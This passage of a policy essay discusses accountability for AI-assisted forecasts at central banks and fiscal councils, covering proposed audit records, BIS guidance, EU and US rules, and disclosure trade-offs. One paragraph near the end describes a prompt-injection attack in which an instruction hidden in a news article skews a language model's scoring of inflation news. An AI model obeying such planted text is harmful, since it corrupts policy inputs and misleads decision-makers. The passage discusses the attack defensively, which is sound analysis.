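A finance minister may take advice from anyone, including a machine, because the minister remains politically responsible and voters can remove the government. English law has treated officials' decisions as the minister's own since the *Carltona* case of 1943, and a British minister could hardly blame software when answering to parliament.

Parliament has difficulty checking budget figures itself, so it depends on budget offices and independent fiscal councils. These bodies do not set taxes or spending, and their authority rests on their analysis. An AI estimate that nobody can explain would therefore do more damage in a fiscal council than in a ministry.

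In Britain, the law makes a committee of three people responsible for the Office for Budget Responsibility's forecasts. Its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned in December 2025 after the office's budget report became accessible online before the chancellor's speech. He took responsibility even though the fault lay in web publishing rather than economics. If someone discovered an AI error, a named person could take responsibility for it in the same way.

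Euro area governments must base their budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. A 2011 EU directive also requires governments to publish the methods, assumptions and parameters behind their official forecasts. This requirement is one of the few rules that would clearly apply to an AI forecast, although lawmakers did not have in mind a foreign supplier's model with billions of parameters. A fiscal council could not seriously endorse such a forecast unless it could test the model. Its endorsement would also add little if it used the same model as the ministry.

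### Mustacchi's proposal

Mustacchi argues that accountability must begin well before the vote, because "AI does not need to make a decision to influence one." A system that sorts millions of data points influences a decision less than one that produces forecasts or recommendations policymakers rely on. The human vote matters less as a system does more to shape which risks a central bank considers. Human oversight helps only if people can understand, question and reject the system's output.

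Mustacchi therefore wants a central bank to be able to reconstruct any analysis in which AI played a material role. The table lists what the bank should know and gives example entries for an invented central bank that used AI to forecast inflation a year ahead.

| What the bank should be able to establish | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| What the system produced | A forecast of 2.1 per cent on 3 March |
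| Who reviewed it | The head of forecasting and one economist |
| Which limits they identified | Few past examples of large rises in energy prices |
| Whether anyone questioned or overrode it | Staff raised it to 2.4 per cent because of business surveys |
| Who took responsibility for using it | The chief economist |

Mustacchi wants to prevent responsibility from being divided so unclearly among models, technical teams and policymakers that nobody can say whose judgment failed, even though the governor is formally responsible. Mustacchi does not ask the bank to publish every output.

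The word "material" is the hardest part to apply. A bank could calculate its baseline with and without the AI and keep a record whenever the AI changes the published figure. That test would miss a tool that summarises 500 business interviews and leaves out the first reports of rising prices, because the omission would not appear in any figure. A safer rule would cover every AI output that reaches the committee's papers or feeds into a figure in them.

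Software agents need a longer record, because an error can enter at any step. In their overview of generative AI, Araujo and colleagues concluded that agents often need systematic testing, validation and monitoring, as well as rigorous human oversight.

Even if central banks do not keep such records of what their economists contribute, they have reason to keep them for a language model. Colleagues can ask an economist next year why a forecast was low, but the supplier may have withdrawn the model by then. A stronger objection is that the record could become a formality, since a reviewer who signs forty forms a month may read none of them carefully. The bank could check for this by counting rejections, because a reviewer who has approved 400 outputs in a row may not be reviewing them. It could also plant an occasional error to see whether reviewers catch it.

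### Guidance that central banks have written for themselves

The most detailed guidance for central banks is the BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025). A task force from the central banks of Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and the United States prepared it. They proposed ten actions:

1. Set up an AI committee with members from different fields.
2. Define principles for responsible use.
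3. Establish an AI framework and update existing guidance.
4. Keep an inventory of AI tools.
5. Map the tools and the people they affect.
6. Assess risks and controls in detail.
7. Monitor the tools regularly.
8. Report anomalies and incidents.
9. Train staff.
10. Keep reviewing the framework.

The task force presented these as actions that central banks "may want to undertake", so they are not binding. Some of its suggested controls for generative AI are close to Mustacchi's proposal, including treating every output as a draft for expert review, labelling work that used generative AI, and assigning clear roles to a model's owner, developer, user and validator. The task force also suggested prohibiting practices such as publishing an AI-generated document without proper review because it is urgent. That would help with Tucker's condition about emergencies, when staff have the strongest reason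 to skip a check.

Another suggested control is to use only AI results that staff can explain. Taken literally, this would rule out most forecasts by language models, because the reasoning they state can be a poor match for what produced the answer.

The ten actions are weaker on outside scrutiny. Staff report incidents to the bank's own AI committee, and no action requires the bank to tell parliament anything. A bad forecast might not count as an incident, because the software may have worked as its makers intended.

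A central bank can bind its own staff with an internal policy on AI, but if the policy is secret, parliament cannot tell whether staff broke it. According to Araujo and colleagues, 30 per cent of the 60 central banks that responded to an Irving Fisher Committee survey in late 2024 had an internal policy, and another 5 per cent, about three banks, had published theirs. A third were still writing one, and 32 per cent had none. In emerging economies, around half of respondents had no guidelines for AI.

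These figures are two years old, and a 2026 policy brief by Araujo, Bruno and colleagues reported notable progress in AI governance since the survey. It also reported that security, privacy and dependence on outside suppliers remained problems. In a SEACEN (2026) survey of central banks in Asia, 95 per cent named information security as a pressing governance concern and 84 per cent named risks from third parties. Both concerns are reasonable, but a bank could deal with them fully and still be unable to explain a forecast to parliament.

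### EU and US rules on public bodies' use of AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to EU institutions as well as companies, so it covers the ECB. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces it there and can fine an institution up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice. For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management, automatic logs and human oversight, among other things.

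The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include macroeconomic analysis. It covers fields such as hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts, where a system can affect a particular person's rights or opportunities. An ECB program that ranked job applicants would therefore count as high-risk, as would a finance ministry's system for deciding who qualifies for a benefit. The list would not cover an ECB program that forecast inflation for about 350 million people, or a ministry model that estimated the cost of raising that benefit.

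The European Commission can add uses only within the fields already listed, so covering monetary policy would probably require new legislation. The requirements for listed uses, which do not include inflation forecasting, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

Under another part of the Act, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A central bank would almost certainly review a statement about interest rates, so it could rely on this exemption even if a language model had written the first draft.

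Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses. They must also apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to public services.

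The Federal Reserve Board published a plan for complying with the memorandum in September 2025. The Board's inflation forecasts would probably not count as high-impact, because a forecast is one of many inputs to a vote and does not determine any particular person's rights. The memorandum covers the executive branch and independent agencies, so it does not bind the Congressional Budget Office, which belongs to Congress.

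### What supervisors expect of commercial banks

Central banks and other supervisors have given commercial banks more specific guidance on checking models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011 and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the guidance, a bank should test a model before use, compare its results with actual outcomes and document its limits. It should also assess whether several models rely on the same data, assumptions or methods and could fail together.

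The most useful idea for central banks is "effective challenge", critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to have them fixed. The Czech National Bank's inflation forest is a difficult case because the governor helped build it. An economist who works for the governor may have the expertise to challenge the model but lack the independence or standing. The three outside teams the bank hired to review its methods had more independence but could only recommend changes.

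The American guidance has two large gaps, even for commercial banks. The agencies described it as unenforceable, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. They also excluded generative AI and AI agents, which they considered too new and fast-changing. The guidance would therefore cover a large bank's inflation forecast if it came from a random forest but not if it came from a language model. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative ones, and could then take further measures.

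The Bank of England and Singapore's central bank also direct their rules at the firms they supervise. Under model-risk principles in force since May 2024, the Bank of England expects certain banks to make a named senior manager responsible for their model-risk framework. Singapore's central bank issued AI guidelines in October that let financial institutions adapt their approach to their risks, according to Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026).

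A central bank could apply the same principles to its own forecasts without waiting for a law. It would have to adapt them, because its errors affect the whole economy and no supervisor reviews its forecasts, while a commercial bank mostly risks its own money and answers to a supervisor.

### One failed forecast

Suppose the invented central bank adopted its staff's 2.4 per cent inflation forecast as the baseline in March and voted seven to two to leave its interest rate unchanged. A year later, inflation is 5.0 per cent, and parliament calls in the governor to ask what went wrong.

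Public documents show that the baseline was 2.6 points too low. They do not show whether the AI, the staff or bad luck was to blame. If the bank has kept the March model and its inputs, staff can run the model again with the energy prices that actually followed. Suppose that it now forecasts 4.2 per cent instead of 2.1. The miss then breaks down as follows:

2.6 = 2.1 (unexpected energy prices) + 0.8 (the model's other errors) − 0.3 (the staff's correction)

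Members of parliament can now ask about the 0.8-point error and see that the staff's judgment improved the forecast. Without the error, the same staff correction would have produced a baseline of 3.2 per cent, and a committee aiming for 2 per cent might well have raised the rate. The breakdown is only approximate because it uses the model's estimate of the effect of energy prices, which may be wrong, as its wage estimate was.

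How much of this parliament could find out depends on which rules the central bank follows.

| Rule or proposal | What members of parliament could learn |
|---|---|
| Existing duties to publish reasons and attend hearings | The baseline, the official reasons and whatever the governor discloses about AI |
| The ten actions from the BIS, if the bank had adopted them | That the bank had listed the tool and assessed its risks, if it chose to share its files |
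| The bank's internal AI policy | Whether staff followed it, if parliament could see both the policy and the files |
| EU AI Act | Nothing about this forecast |
| US memorandum on federal AI use | Perhaps that the tool was in use, but not what it forecast in March |
| US model-risk guidance, if the bank had chosen to follow it | Test results, known limits and challenges, but only for a model that is not generative AI |
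| The record proposed by Mustacchi, if parliament had access | The AI's forecast, its reviewers and known limits, the staff's change and who approved its use |

The law protects much of this material from outside scrutiny. Britain's Freedom of Information Act does not cover information that the Bank of England holds for monetary policy, and the Bank publishes transcripts of its rate meetings only after eight years. The Federal Reserve releases transcripts and staff forecasts after about five. US law bars Congress's auditors from examining the Federal Reserve's deliberations and decisions on monetary policy. The EU's auditors may examine how efficiently the ECB is managed, but not whether its interest-rate policy was right.

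These limits protect committees from political pressure, but they could also keep outsiders from examining the software that informed a decision. A transcript released after eight years would be little help if the bank no longer had the model. *Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking* (Chapman, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, warned that past results from AI tools are often hard to replicate because the training data changes. A bank that rents a language model may be unable to keep a copy, but it could test the model with varied inputs before the decision and store all the answers.

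Even a complete record would not prove that the committee would have voted differently. Politicians would also be tempted to judge the March decision by what they learned later. It would be fairer to judge whether the bank had good reason to rely on the forecast at the time. An honest reviewer could conclude that a forecast was reasonable even though it missed by 2.6 points, or that an accurate forecast was just lucky.

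### The Bernanke review as a precedent

Few members of parliament could rerun a forecasting model themselves, but they could ask an outside expert to do it. After inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, the Bank of England's governing board invited that kind of scrutiny by asking Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review the Bank's forecasting. He published his findings in April 2024.

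Bernanke compared the Bank with other central banks and studied its models, software and working methods. He found that its forecasts had become much less accurate, but other forecasters had also done badly, which suggested that the Bank was not wholly to blame. He also found serious faults at the Bank, including out-of-date software and a main model with significant shortcomings that staff had worked around with makeshift fixes. He made twelve recommendations, and the Bank committed to acting on all of them.

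Anyone could use the public record to compare the Bank's forecasts with outcomes, but Bernanke needed access to staff and systems to see how the Bank had produced those forecasts. His review also showed that a central bank can open its models to an outsider without giving up control of interest rates.

The review has some weaknesses as a template for AI. The Bank commissioned it and chose the reviewer, and the findings came a year and a half after inflation peaked. Parliament would have a stronger check if it could start such a review itself. The Bank's main model was also still running when Bernanke began his review, and economists had published its equations years earlier. A reviewer of a commercial language model might find that the old version was no longer available and that nobody at the central bank had ever seen its inner workings.

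The US guidance for commercial banks notes that a supplier might not hand over a model's code, data or methods. A central bank could prepare for this in its contract by requiring the supplier to keep each version of the model available for several years and let an independent reviewer test it. A small central bank may have too little bargaining power to get such terms alone, so several could negotiate together.

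### What disclosure could cost

Publishing an AI forecast just before a rate decision could move markets and give its first readers an advantage. This is a good reason to delay disclosure but a weak reason to refuse it permanently. The ECB already publishes an account of each policy meeting about four weeks later, by which time much of the information about that decision has lost its value to traders.

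Releasing the model itself is riskier, because traders could use it to calculate the bank's next forecast within minutes of new data. That is not always harmful, since central banks want markets to understand how they respond to the economy. The Federal Reserve, for example, publishes the code of its FRB/US model. But traders might treat the AI's output as a preview of the vote, even if the committee gives it little weight. Market interest rates would then react to the model's errors.

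Outsiders might also try to change the forecast. Suppose a central bank scores news stories, and each story about rising prices adds one point to an index. A trader who knew the sources and had bet on higher interest rates could pay for a few dozen such stories. If a language model scored the stories, hiding an instruction in a single article might be enough. The BIS task force listed this attack, known as prompt injection, among the threats to generative AI. A bank could describe its scoring method in general terms and keep the exact instructions and list of sources confidential until it replaced them.

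Disclosure can also make people less candid. In 1993 the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that officials then became less willing to voice disagreement. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) also found more conformity among less experienced members, but those members came better prepared, and the benefit seemed to outweigh the harm. If staff reviews of AI forecasts were disclosed, some staff might check more carefully, while others might avoid writing down doubts that could embarrass the bank.

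A bank could limit these drawbacks by disclosing in stages. On the day of the decision, it would state which parts of the analysis used AI. A few weeks later, a parliamentary committee or an independent auditor could read the full record in confidence, and the public would see it after several years. On the first day, the bank could also publish a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that software calculates from its contents. Anyone who later received the record could recalculate the code, and a different result would show that someone had changed the record.
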